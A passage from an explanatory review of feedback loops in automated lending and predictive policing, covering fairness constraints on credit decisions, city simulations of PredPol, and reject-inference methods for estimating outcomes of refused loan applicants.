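So far a refusal has cost the lender information and left the applicant as she was. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what lending decisions do to the applicants' scores. A borrower who repays gains $c_+$ points, one who defaults loses $c_-$ points, and a refused applicant's score does not change. If people with score $x$ repay with probability $\rho(x)$, a loan changes their score on average by

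$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)-c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score of anyone more than two-thirds likely to repay. A bank that loses four dollars on a default for every dollar it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. It therefore refuses applicants with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, even though a loan would raise their scores on average.

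In a hypothetical example, a disadvantaged group consists of four equal-sized bands with repayment rates of 90%, 75%, 50% and 30%, and the bank approves them in that order.

| Share of the group approved | Repayment rate in the last band approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | +13.1 |
| 50% | 75% | +17.8 |
| 75% | 50% | +8.4 |
| 100% | 30% | −12.2 |

The profit-maximizing bank stops at the first row. Liu and colleagues prove that it never lowers a group's average score as long as the bank's break-even point is stricter than the borrower's, which they consider the normal case. The group's average score may still rise much less than it could.

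They then add fairness constraints. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. In the example, moving from the first row to the second would help the disadvantaged group. If the bank had to match a better-off group's approval rate of 75%, the disadvantaged group would gain less than if the bank only sought profit. If that rate were 100%, the group would end up worse off than with no loans at all. Such over-lending is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank earns most of its profit from the larger group and would rather make some bad loans to the small group than turn away good customers in the large one.

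Equal opportunity, the other constraint they study, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. It too can lead to over-lending, but it can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the ordinary cut-off already approves a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the lender's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and maximizing profit did not. When the loss was ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered it. The repayment rates are real, but the model assumes that a score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, and it covers only one round of lending.

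If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group, it makes fewer loans to them than would be most profitable, and a fairness constraint is then more likely to help. Selective labels preserve this error, as in the 20-loan example, which strengthens the case for such constraints. Liu and colleagues also propose replacing the constraints with a cut-off chosen to raise the group's scores most for a given loss of profit, but to choose it the bank would need to know repayment rates below its current cut-off.

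### The delayed cost of ignoring fairness

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, extended this model so that refusal can also lower a score. Their lender chooses from a set of policies, each the best on current data for some weight on fairness between 0 and 1. They ask whether a fairer policy from the set would have served both sides better once people's scores had changed.

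The main theorem uses Rawlsian fairness, which judges a policy by how the worse-off group fares. Suppose that approving a disadvantaged applicant exactly at the break-even point makes her, on average, less costly to the lender the next time she applies than refusing her would. Then for any policy that gives fairness little or no weight, there is a fairer policy that does at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group after scores have changed, and strictly better for one of them.

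For example, the earlier lender earns 100 dollars when a borrower repays and loses 900 when she defaults, so it expects no profit today from an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying. If she repays and her chance rises to 92%, her next loan is worth 20 dollars on average. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing further. Approving her today is therefore worth an average of 18 dollars in the next round, so the lender can afford to approve applicants slightly below its break-even point.

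The theorem needs two more conditions if fairness means closing the gap between groups, because the lender can also do that by refusing more of the better-off group. The lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must exceed its loss on the other group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other. In simulations on the 2003 credit scores, the gains from this version of fairness never made up for the losses, because white applicants were the large majority. Under the Rawlsian version, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice when repayment added 75 points and default subtracted 150. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change.

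The comparison counts costs only after scores have moved, so it omits the lender's losses on the first round of extra loans. Those losses are close to zero for applicants just below break-even, but lowering the threshold by 75 points also admits applicants well below it. The theorem also assumes that a higher score reflects a real rise in the chance of repayment and that the lender knows this chance at every score, including scores at which it has never approved a loan.

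Valdrighi and colleagues warn about measuring a lender by its accuracy. They simulated a case in which defaults lower scores and nothing raises them. As the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, the group's average chance of repaying fell, yet the lender's accuracy improved. Refusal was now the correct decision for more of these applicants, so the model made fewer mistakes. This false improvement disappeared when the lender's costs included only the loans it made.

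### Low expectations that come true

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) describes a loop in which employers' low opinion of a group of workers is correct. Workers from two initially identical groups decide whether to invest in a skill. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and give the better job to those who seem likely enough to have the skill.

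An example with invented numbers shows how the groups can end up with different skill levels. A skilled worker passes the test 40% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. An unskilled worker gets an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fails. Employers promote workers only if they are at least 80% sure that they are skilled. If employers believe that 80% of one group is skilled, a worker from that group with an unclear result has a 92% chance of being skilled, so they promote on that result. Skilled workers in that group always get promoted and unskilled ones do 20% of the time, so the skill raises a worker's chances by 80 percentage points. If employers believe that only 40% of the other group is skilled, the chance after an unclear result is 67%, so they promote only workers who pass. In that group, the skill raises a worker's chances by just 40 points. If the cost of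 learning the skill is spread evenly between zero and the full value of the promotion, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second will learn it, which matches what employers believed.

No employer can end this loop alone, because workers choose whether to learn before they know whom they will work for. Coate and Loury found that requiring equal promotion rates sometimes removes the stereotype. But employers who still think poorly of a group may comply by lowering the standard for it, which gives its members less reason to learn the skill. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) reports laboratory experiments with simple hiring games. Subsidies for hiring the disfavoured group almost eliminated discrimination while they lasted, but few of the gains survived their removal.

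Coate and Loury's argument carries over to credit if people who expect a refusal have less reason to save or to keep their accounts in order. A few random approvals would then mislead an investigator by confirming the low estimate, because people made their choices while expecting refusal. In the 20-loan example, random approvals would instead show that the group repays at 93%.

### Looking and not looking

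Pagan and colleagues place lending and policing in the same class of feedback loop, but the two use data differently. The urn model of policing adds up incidents, so extra visits make an area look worse. A lender calculates a default rate, which becomes more accurate with extra loans to a group. Policing predictions therefore reinforce themselves in the areas police visit, whereas a lender's mistaken estimate of a group's risk goes uncorrected when the lender doesn't lend to that group.

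A police department that switched to incidents per visit would solve its own problem, but it could then have the same problem as the lender. If a few quiet early visits led it to stop patrolling an area, it would never resume. The Horvitz–Thompson weights that correct the urn model do not help a lender with a strict cut-off, because applicants below the cut-off have no chance of selection. This may be why the error of a method from the same family grew out of control when Valdrighi and colleagues included it in their simulation of selective labels.

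### What limits the lending loop

Competition from rival lenders is the most important limit on the loop. Suppose three lenders each make 20 loans of their own to the group that repays at 93%. The chance that all three wrongly stop lending to the group is 0.4%, compared with 16% for a single lender. This protection requires independent evidence. If all three buy the same score, built from the same past loans, the chance is still 16%. The many hiring firms that fall into perpetual underestimation also learn from a shared record.

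Some lenders do use different data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines an online platform that uses non-traditional information alongside the usual credit data to approve and price personal loans automatically. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show how an analyst could use such differences between lenders. If the choice of lender affects whether applicants get a loan but not whether they would repay it, one lender's approvals provide some information about the applicants another refuses. They concede that the conditions for an exact answer are too strong. In consumer credit, the assumption that the choice of lender is unrelated to repayment is doubtful because applicants choose where to apply.

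A lender also learns a little about applicants just below its cut-off from borrowers just above it, and its old loans remain informative if its lending standards were once looser. Neither source helps much with applicants unlike anyone it has ever approved.

Looking for another lender can itself lower an applicant's credit score. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the score unchanged, but note that in reality a denied application may lower it slightly. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a refused applicant who tries one lender after another can see her score fall a little further with each credit check.

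## Simulations of predictive policing on city data

The urn model has only two areas and two crime rates, while a real city has hundreds of areas and crime that shifts from month to month. Several research teams have therefore run forecasting formulas on records or surveys from actual cities. No city has a complete list of its crimes, so each team had to choose a substitute, and most also needed a rule for how many extra crimes a patrol discovers.

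### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known simulation concerns drug crime, because people report their drug use in public health surveys, which provides a measure that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) combined a national drug survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each small square of the city. The estimates vary mainly with population density, but drug arrests in police records clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and non-white. These areas had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

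Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

This part of the study has no feedback loop, because the formula used the real records of 2011, which did not depend on the squares it flagged. The disparity therefore came from the records. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac increased the day's recorded crimes in every flagged square by 20% and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The formula then predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in the flagged squares, compared with a run without the extra crimes.

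As described, this loop is bounded. The 20% increase applies to each day's real records, not to a total inflated by earlier rounds, so a square flagged every day would end up with 1.2 times its real number of records. This distortion is small compared with a 200-fold gap in the starting data.

The survey estimates also have a weakness, because they place drug crimes where drug users live. Lum defends this choice in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she and Isaac worked. She writes that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. But officers on patrol cannot see into homes, so even even-handed patrols would record more street dealing than private use.

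### The reply about drug arrests

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) replied in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that place-based systems mostly forecast crimes that the public reports, such as robbery, burglary and assault, rather than arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. All three accept that reported crime could also produce a feedback loop, but say it would draw police towards places where residents were already calling them. They add that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion over. PredPol has likewise said that it uses no data on arrests, drug offences or traffic citations (cited in Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*), and that its information comes directly from victims (PredPol, 2019).

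If that is right, the loop should be weak. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6%. If officers contributed only 6% of the records in the urn model's Oakland example, the long-run share of patrols would be off by about 0.4 percentage points.

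Lum answers that she and Isaac used crime reports, which include incidents that led to no arrest, and that they chose drug crime because it has an independent measure. She says their argument applies to any police records that over-represent some places. She and Isaac also doubted that drug forecasting would remain hypothetical. In *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, an article for The Appeal, they point to a federal forecasting contest whose "street crime" category included drug offences, and in which a team led by Mohler won prizes. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict for San Francisco. The emails don't show that any department used PredPol to predict drug crime.

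Lum and Isaac disagree with Brantingham and colleagues about whether victims' reports are a safe replacement for drug arrest data, but the two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Brantingham and colleagues do not dispute what the formula would do with biased drug arrests, and Lum and Isaac do not claim that PredPol's customers were forecasting drug crime.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

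Akpinar and colleagues tested this by simulating a system that uses only victims' reports. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across the city's 19 urban districts and asks whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of those victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

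The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes with the same kind of aftershock model that PredPol uses, and matched the number in each district to the survey. They then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its surveyed reporting rate. After training on about four years of data, the software made daily forecasts for 189 days. The researchers counted the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts, about 5.7% of the city, as hot spots. They repeated the whole process 50 times. The software's task was unusually easy because a model of the same type had generated the crimes.

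When trained on all crimes, the model gave every district about the right number of hot spots. When it was trained only on reported crimes, Usaquén received 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy received 126.1%. The difference follows from the survey figures. The last column of the table gives the average lowest true crime rate, in crimes per day, at which a square became a hot spot. The simulation shrank the population fortyfold to save time.

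| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Residents who reported a crime | Crime needed for a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 1.8% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6% | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to receive a patrol. The errors did not correspond to the districts' social class. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, and Kennedy is working and lower class.

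Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but the software often chose the wrong squares, because a single rate for a district cannot show which of its squares had the most unreported crimes. A real department would also find that the victim surveys used to estimate reporting rates record where victims live, not where the crimes happened. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas, which requires no survey. This method can flag areas with unusual records but cannot estimate how much crime is missing.

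The Bogotá simulation does not include patrols, so it has no feedback loop for the urn correction to remove. Akpinar and colleagues expect real patrols to change both crime and reporting. For instance, if patrols deterred crime, reports would fall, and the software might then move patrols away from the places where they were effective.

### Hot spots from random crime

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) tested whether hot spots could form where none existed. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 40 by 40 squares, so every square had the same true crime rate. Each day they ran PredPol's formula to produce a forecast, which affected how many crimes the police recorded. The chance of recording a crime was 30% in squares with forecasts at least two standard deviations below the average,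 and it increased with the forecast up to a maximum at two standard deviations above the average.

The loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the squares had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one. Chapman and colleagues conclude that a model can create a biased feedback loop without biased data. But the loop did not appear in all their runs. When they removed the effect of patrols on the records, the formula correctly treated the random crime as background and produced no hot spots. The squares also did not separate when the background recording rate was higher and patrols added less to it. A test on sparser data, modelled on British police records, was inconclusive.

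Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that limited police numbers may explain the result better than the model does. If only ten areas can receive patrols, those ten will accumulate extra records even if the formula ranks every area equally. They also point out that the hot spots disappeared when the patrols' effect was removed from the data, even though the model stayed the same, which is evidence against blaming the model.

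The first objection only partly applies to the rule that Chapman and colleagues describe, because that rule spreads the extra recording over most of the grid instead of ten areas. But it still compares each square with the average, so the squares with the highest forecasts get the most extra recording, even if their lead is tiny and due only to luck. A rule that ignored small differences would have had much less to reinforce.

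The two studies examined different errors, although Semsar and colleagues present their finding as a disagreement with Akpinar and colleagues, who traced bias to the data. In Bogotá, the data were wrong before the first forecast, and a simple moving average made much the same mistakes as the aftershock model. On the random grid, the data started out fair and became distorted because recording depended on the forecasts. In both cases, the software treated the number of recorded crimes as the number of crimes committed. The remedy is the same whether one blames the data or a model that does not account for how the data were produced.

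### PredPol against ordinary hot-spot maps in Baltimore

Police departments that give up predictive software often use simpler maps of past crime to decide where to send officers. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with such maps in Baltimore. They made the maps using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each past crime and adds up the bumps. One version used only the past month's records, as hot-spot policing typically does. The other started with the same full year of records as PredPol.

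They took 207,447 crimes from the city's public records and treated them as all the crime there was. The simulation covers 300 days from 1 January 2019, with the crimes of 2018 as its starting history. Each day, the method under test distributes either 40 or 400 officers. Any officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so $k$ officers detect it with probability

$$1-(1-0.5)^k$$

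The chance of detecting a crime is 50% with one officer, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. Residents also report each crime with probability 0.4, wherever it happens. Semsar and colleagues calculated this reporting probability from national reporting rates and Baltimore's mix of crimes. In half of the settings they set it to zero, leaving only the crimes that officers detect. The detected and reported crimes then go into the data for the next day's allocation. The researchers used either all crimes or aggravated assaults alone, which makes eight settings in total, and ran each setting 20 times.

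PredPol did best on average. With it, officers detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and the second-largest in the other. It spread officers most evenly across neighbourhoods in six settings, while the one-month map spread them least evenly in all eight. Semsar and colleagues measured racial fairness by the gaps between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of officers and in officers relative to crime. PredPol had the smallest gap in five settings on the first measure and six on the second.

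Its lead shrank as the days passed. By the last day, the one-year map was detecting the most crimes in six of the eight settings. The next table shows in how many settings each method got worse over the 300 days.

| What got worse | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
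| Share of crimes detected | 5 | 6 | 3 |

PredPol also changed fastest on most of the fairness measures, and the one-year map usually changed most slowly. This may be because they treat old records differently. In the urn model, discarding old records sped up the feedback loop. In the city simulations, all the crimes of 2018 entered the history, and only later records depended on where officers were. The one-year map gives those old records as much weight as new ones, whereas PredPol gives recent crimes more weight and the one-month map soon drops the old records.

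Accuracy, measured as the share of crimes detected, tended to be highest in the settings that spread officers most evenly. This follows partly from the detection formula. A neighbourhood's first officer adds 50 percentage points to the chance of detecting a crime there and the second adds only 25, so concentrating officers reduces what each one adds. A different detection rule could change the ranking of the methods. Racial fairness showed no such relationship with accuracy.

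An earlier simulation for Indianapolis, led by one of PredPol's founders, did find that changing the software to reduce ethnic and racial disparities in patrols would make it somewhat less accurate. The Markup (2021) reports that the unmodified software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. PredPol did not adopt the change, and its chief executive said that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

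### Which way Baltimore drifted

In Baltimore, PredPol shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used data on all crimes. With all crimes, the places that most often received more than their share of officers included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly white. All three methods over-policed Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood.

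Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations. A drift towards white neighbourhoods could therefore narrow the racial gap at first and later open one in the other direction. Semsar and colleagues found that whenever a racial gap shrank, the drift was towards the group that had started with less police attention. They did not run the simulations for longer to see whether the gap would reopen, because real changes in crime would have mixed with the effect of the loop.

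That mixing already affects the 300-day results, because Baltimore's crime moved around during 2019 for reasons unrelated to the simulated policing, while in all eight settings the new data depended on where the officers were. None of the settings shows how the maps would have changed if every crime had been recorded, so we don't know how much the feedback loop contributed to the drift towards white neighbourhoods. The finding does show that a result from Oakland's drug records cannot predict which group would be policed more in another city.

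### How much a simulated patrol discovers

A simulation can prove that a given formula, combined with a given rule for patrols, produces a feedback loop. It can also refute a general claim, as the Bogotá study did with the claim that victims' reports are free of bias. It doesn't measure how strong the loop is in a real city, because the researchers set that strength themselves when they chose how much crime a patrol discovers.

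The Oakland simulation assumes that police presence increases recorded crime by 20%, and the Baltimore simulation assumes a much larger effect. In the Baltimore simulation, when residents report crimes and the data count each crime once, a crime has a 40% chance of being recorded in a neighbourhood without officers and a 70% chance in a neighbourhood with one officer. More officers could raise this chance to at most 100%, so no neighbourhood could have more than 2.5 times the records of another with the same amount of crime. Without residents' reports, this limit disappears because a neighbourhood without officers produces no new records.

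For most crimes, the rule in the Baltimore simulation seems to overstate how much an officer's presence adds to recorded crime. In a neighbourhood with one officer, three out of every seven records would exist only because she was there. If police on the scene account for about 6% of reports, an officer seldom makes that much difference. The rule also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so it leaves out the differences in reporting seen in Bogotá.

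All four simulations assume that patrols do not deter crime, an omission that matters most where patrols discover little additional crime. If patrols in Oakland added 20% to the records but also prevented 16% to 21% of crimes, as in the British railway trials, records in the flagged squares would rise by about 1% or fall by about 5%, and the loop would vanish or reverse. Drug use may not respond to patrols as crime at railway stations does, however. In Baltimore, one officer would have to prevent about 43% of a neighbourhood's crime to offset the records she adds.

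The simulated officers also go exactly where the software sends them. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, real officers visited the predicted boxes between calls, so the forecasts determined only part of their day. But Semsar and colleagues note that officers may be more vigilant inside a predicted area, which would make each visit produce more records than their formula allows.

Some newer models include more of these responses. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, makes reporting depend on trust in institutions and counts simulated crimes separately from simulated reports. Its hot-spot patrols reduce crime where they go and push some of it elsewhere. However, each added response needs an estimate of its strength, and estimates of the effects of patrols have to come from observing real patrols.

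## Tests on past loans: can lenders infer what refused applicants would have done?

Lenders usually keep the applications they turn down, so they know what a refused applicant earned and owed but not whether she would have repaid. The missing outcomes can outnumber the known ones several times over. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that the American online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and refused 337,277 applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%. The default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 89%, if none of them would have.

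Reject inference is a family of statistical methods for estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. If the estimates were accurate, a lender could correct the feedback loop in its own model without making extra loans.

### One set of records, several answers

The main methods can give very different results from the same records. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 600 from people with steady incomes and 400 from people with irregular incomes. It approves 500 of the steady earners, of whom 10% default, and 100 of the irregular earners, of whom 30% default.

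Reweighting applies the Horvitz–Thompson method to loans, so an approved steady earner counts 1.2 times (600 divided by 500) and an approved irregular earner counts four times. The estimated default rate is 18% for all applicants, compared with 13% for approved applicants. The estimate for irregular earners stays at 30% because the method assumes that the refused ones would have defaulted as often as the approved ones.

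Self-labelling trains a model on the approved loans, uses it to predict outcomes for the refused applicants, and adds the predictions to the training data as if they were observed outcomes. In the simplest version, the lender labels refused applicants as defaulters if their predicted risk is above a chosen cutoff and as repayers otherwise. If the cutoff is 20%, all 300 refused irregular earners become defaulters, and the retrained model puts the default rate of irregular earners at 82.5%. If it is 50%, they all become repayers and the rate falls to 7.5%, though in neither case has the lender learned anything new about them.

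Two gentler versions are fuzzy augmentation and parceling. Fuzzy augmentation counts each refused irregular earner as 30% of a default and 70% of a repayment, which leaves the estimated default rate at 30%. With parceling, the analyst can assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores. If she assumes they default 1.5 times as often, the estimate for irregular earners becomes 41%.

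Selection models try to estimate this extra risk from the data. The best known, published by the economist James Heckman in 1979, has one equation for approval and another for default, and estimates whether the factors missing from the two are related. Suppose the 400 irregular earners applied in equal numbers to two branches with similar customers. The strict branch approved 10% of them, and 20% of those defaulted. The lenient branch approved 40%, and 32.5% of those defaulted. The loan officers were probably noticing something that the file leaves out, because the lenient branch's borrowers defaulted more often despite looking the same on file. Heckman's model assumes that such hidden factors follow a bell curve, which implies that about 50% would default if a branch approved everyone. A straight line through the same two points gives 57.5%. Neither branch approved more than 40%, so the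 lender can't tell from its records which curve is right.

| Method | What it assumes about refused irregular earners | Estimated default rate of all irregular earners |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, fuzzy augmentation | They default as often as approved ones | 30% |
| Self-labelling, line at 50% | They all repay | 7.5% |
| Self-labelling, line at 20% | They all default | 82.5% |
| Parceling | They default 1.5 times as often as approved ones | 41% |
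| Selection model | Hidden factors follow a bell curve | about 50% |

### What the records cannot settle

The main objection, raised by the statisticians David Hand and William Henley in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993), is that each method needs an assumption about the refused applicants that the lender cannot check with its own data. According to Wiserfunding's *Solving Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring*, some sceptics go further and hold that reliable reject inference is impossible unless the lender lends to a sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. The dispute is still open. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some researchers attribute any benefit to chance, while others consider the methods good practice that can bring moderate gains.

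Tom (2023), in *Reject Inference Fallacies*, agrees that guesses from a model built on approved loans add no information, but argues that such a model already extrapolates quite well to refused applicants. That is plausible if the lender decided only on characteristics in its file and the model has the right form, because refused applicants would then default about as often as the model predicts. Reject inference's assumptions are safest in this case, but it also has the least to add. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, examine the harder case, where a missing variable connects acceptance to repayment. For instance, a loan officer might override a good score because of a court judgment that the data don't include. Lenders really need reject inference in such cases, but its assumptions are hardest to defend there.

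The missing outcomes also make it hard to tell which of two models is better. Mansouri gives an extreme example, adapted here to lending. A lender knows the outcomes for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those repaid. One model predicts that everybody repays and another that nobody does. On the known outcomes, each is right half the time, and more records of the same kind would not show which is better. Over all applicants, the first model is right 87.5% of the time if everyone refused would have repaid, and 12.5% of the time if they would all have defaulted.

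Mansouri therefore sets a limit on how far the odds of default may differ between refused and approved applicants with the same characteristics, then calculates a range instead of a single answer. If the odds may differ by at most a factor of two, between 18% and 46% of the refused irregular earners in the earlier example would default. The limit has to come from outside the data. Some tests hid known loan repayments and then revealed about 16% of the hidden outcomes. Revealing outcomes chosen for how much they would clarify removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest losses, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random.

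### The German bank

One way around the objection is to use a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts repayment but is unrelated to approval among applicants who match on repayment and the other characteristics. Suppose that 80% of irregular earners who default have no landline, compared with 40% of those who repay, and that the lender ignored landlines. If 60% of the refused irregular earners have no landline, then half of the refused irregular earners would have defaulted, because 60% is halfway between 40% and 80%.

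The method is unreliable when the shadow variable is a weak predictor. If the two figures were 42% and 40%, and 41% of the refused applicants had no landline, the answer would still be one half. But an error of one percentage point in the 41% would change the answer to none or all of them.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalysed a published study of a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Bücker reproduced the study's results exactly, but found that the bank's data contained no usable shadow variable. The data therefore could not be used to determine how strongly acceptance had depended on repayment, which the correction was meant to account for. The default rate was 4% among accepted applicants, but could have been anywhere from 2% to 61% among all applicants. A second, much larger set of credit data had no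 usable shadow variable either.

Bücker argues that this follows from how banks select applicants. A bank tries to use every characteristic that predicts repayment, and a characteristic it used for selection can't be a shadow variable. The more of these characteristics a bank uses, the fewer candidates remain. Standard statistical output may also hide the problem. In Bücker's simulations with a very weak shadow variable and 8,000 cases, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. A more robust method achieved 95% coverage, but its interval was unbounded in 93% of runs, which is appropriate when the data contain almost no information about the value.

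### A lender that approved people at random

Most studies of reject inference have tested it on approved loans, which leave out refused applicants just as the data it is meant to repair does. *Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025) used better data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. Of these 1,967 applicants, 66% went at least three months without paying, which the study counts as default, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way.

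Monedo approved 20% to 40% of applications. At those rates, the random sample implies that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. Monedo's refusals were therefore right far more often than not, though at least one refused applicant in seven would have repaid. Either the study's file of refused applicants is incomplete or the random sample came from a different mix of people. The file holds only 18,047 refusals, and even if all of those applicants would have defaulted, the overall default rate would have been 58%, which is below the random sample's rate.

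Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with nine corrections and tested each on the random sample. They also trained one model that ignored refused applicants. For some of these models, the table gives the default rate among the applicants each would have approved, averaged over approval rates of 20% to 40%.

| Training method | Default rate among those approved |
|---|---|
| Label every refused applicant a defaulter | 31.4% |
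| Self-labelling with a fixed line | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Ignore refused applicants | 23.9% |
| Heckman's selection model | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-labelling | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine corrections had a better average rank across four performance measures than ignoring refused applicants, and three of those were only slightly better. The team's own method, a successor to the one in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), was clearly the best. It discards the refused applicants who least resemble accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who most resemble accepted ones, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the cases where its predictions are most confident, and a more powerful model trains on the result. Compared with ignoring refused applicants, this prevented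 about 18 defaults per 1,000 loans.

The team gained more by changing how a lender tests its model. Their Bayesian evaluation adds refused applicants to the test data and randomly marks each one as defaulting or repaying, using the chance of default from an earlier score. It repeats this many times and averages the results. This applies reject inference to the test data instead of the training data. On Monedo's random sample, testing on accepted applicants alone misjudged the default rate among approved loans by about 3.6 percentage points, while the Bayesian method was off by 1.3. In a simulation with artificial applicants, the accepted-only test predicted a default rate of about 1% when the true rate was 21%.

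A lender that underestimates defaults will approve too many people. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that Bayesian evaluation could raise the return on each dollar lent by up to 5.76 percentage points by helping the lender choose how many applicants to approve, while their training method could add up to 2.07 points. Both figures depend on assumed loan sizes and interest rates, not on Monedo's accounts. The larger gain from evaluation makes sense because choosing an approval rate requires only a good estimate of the overall default rate, and many wrong guesses about individuals can cancel out.

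Hand and Henley's objection also applies to Bayesian evaluation, because the earlier score comes from the same selected data. In the simulations, Bayesian evaluation became less accurate when hidden factors influenced approval, but it was still more accurate than testing on accepted applicants alone. Heckman's model produced better scorecards than bias-aware self-labelling only when staff overrode the score in more than a fifth of cases. Monedo's approvals were fully automatic, which suits the team's methods, and two-thirds of its applicants defaulted, a rate few mainstream banks would see.

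### Looking better while getting worse

A lender that tests its model only on approved loans leaves out everyone it refused, so a model that is getting worse can appear to improve. Suppose 220 of 1,000 applicants would default. The model approves 880, of whom 140 default, and refuses 120, of whom 80 would have defaulted. Its decisions are correct for 82% of all applicants and about 84% of the approved ones. After retraining, the model is stricter and refuses another 200 of these applicants, of whom 60 would have defaulted. Accuracy on approved loans rises to 88%, but accuracy on all applicants falls to 74%. If a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, total profit falls by about 4%, even though profit per loan rises. The applicants are the same before and after retraining, unlike in the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues.

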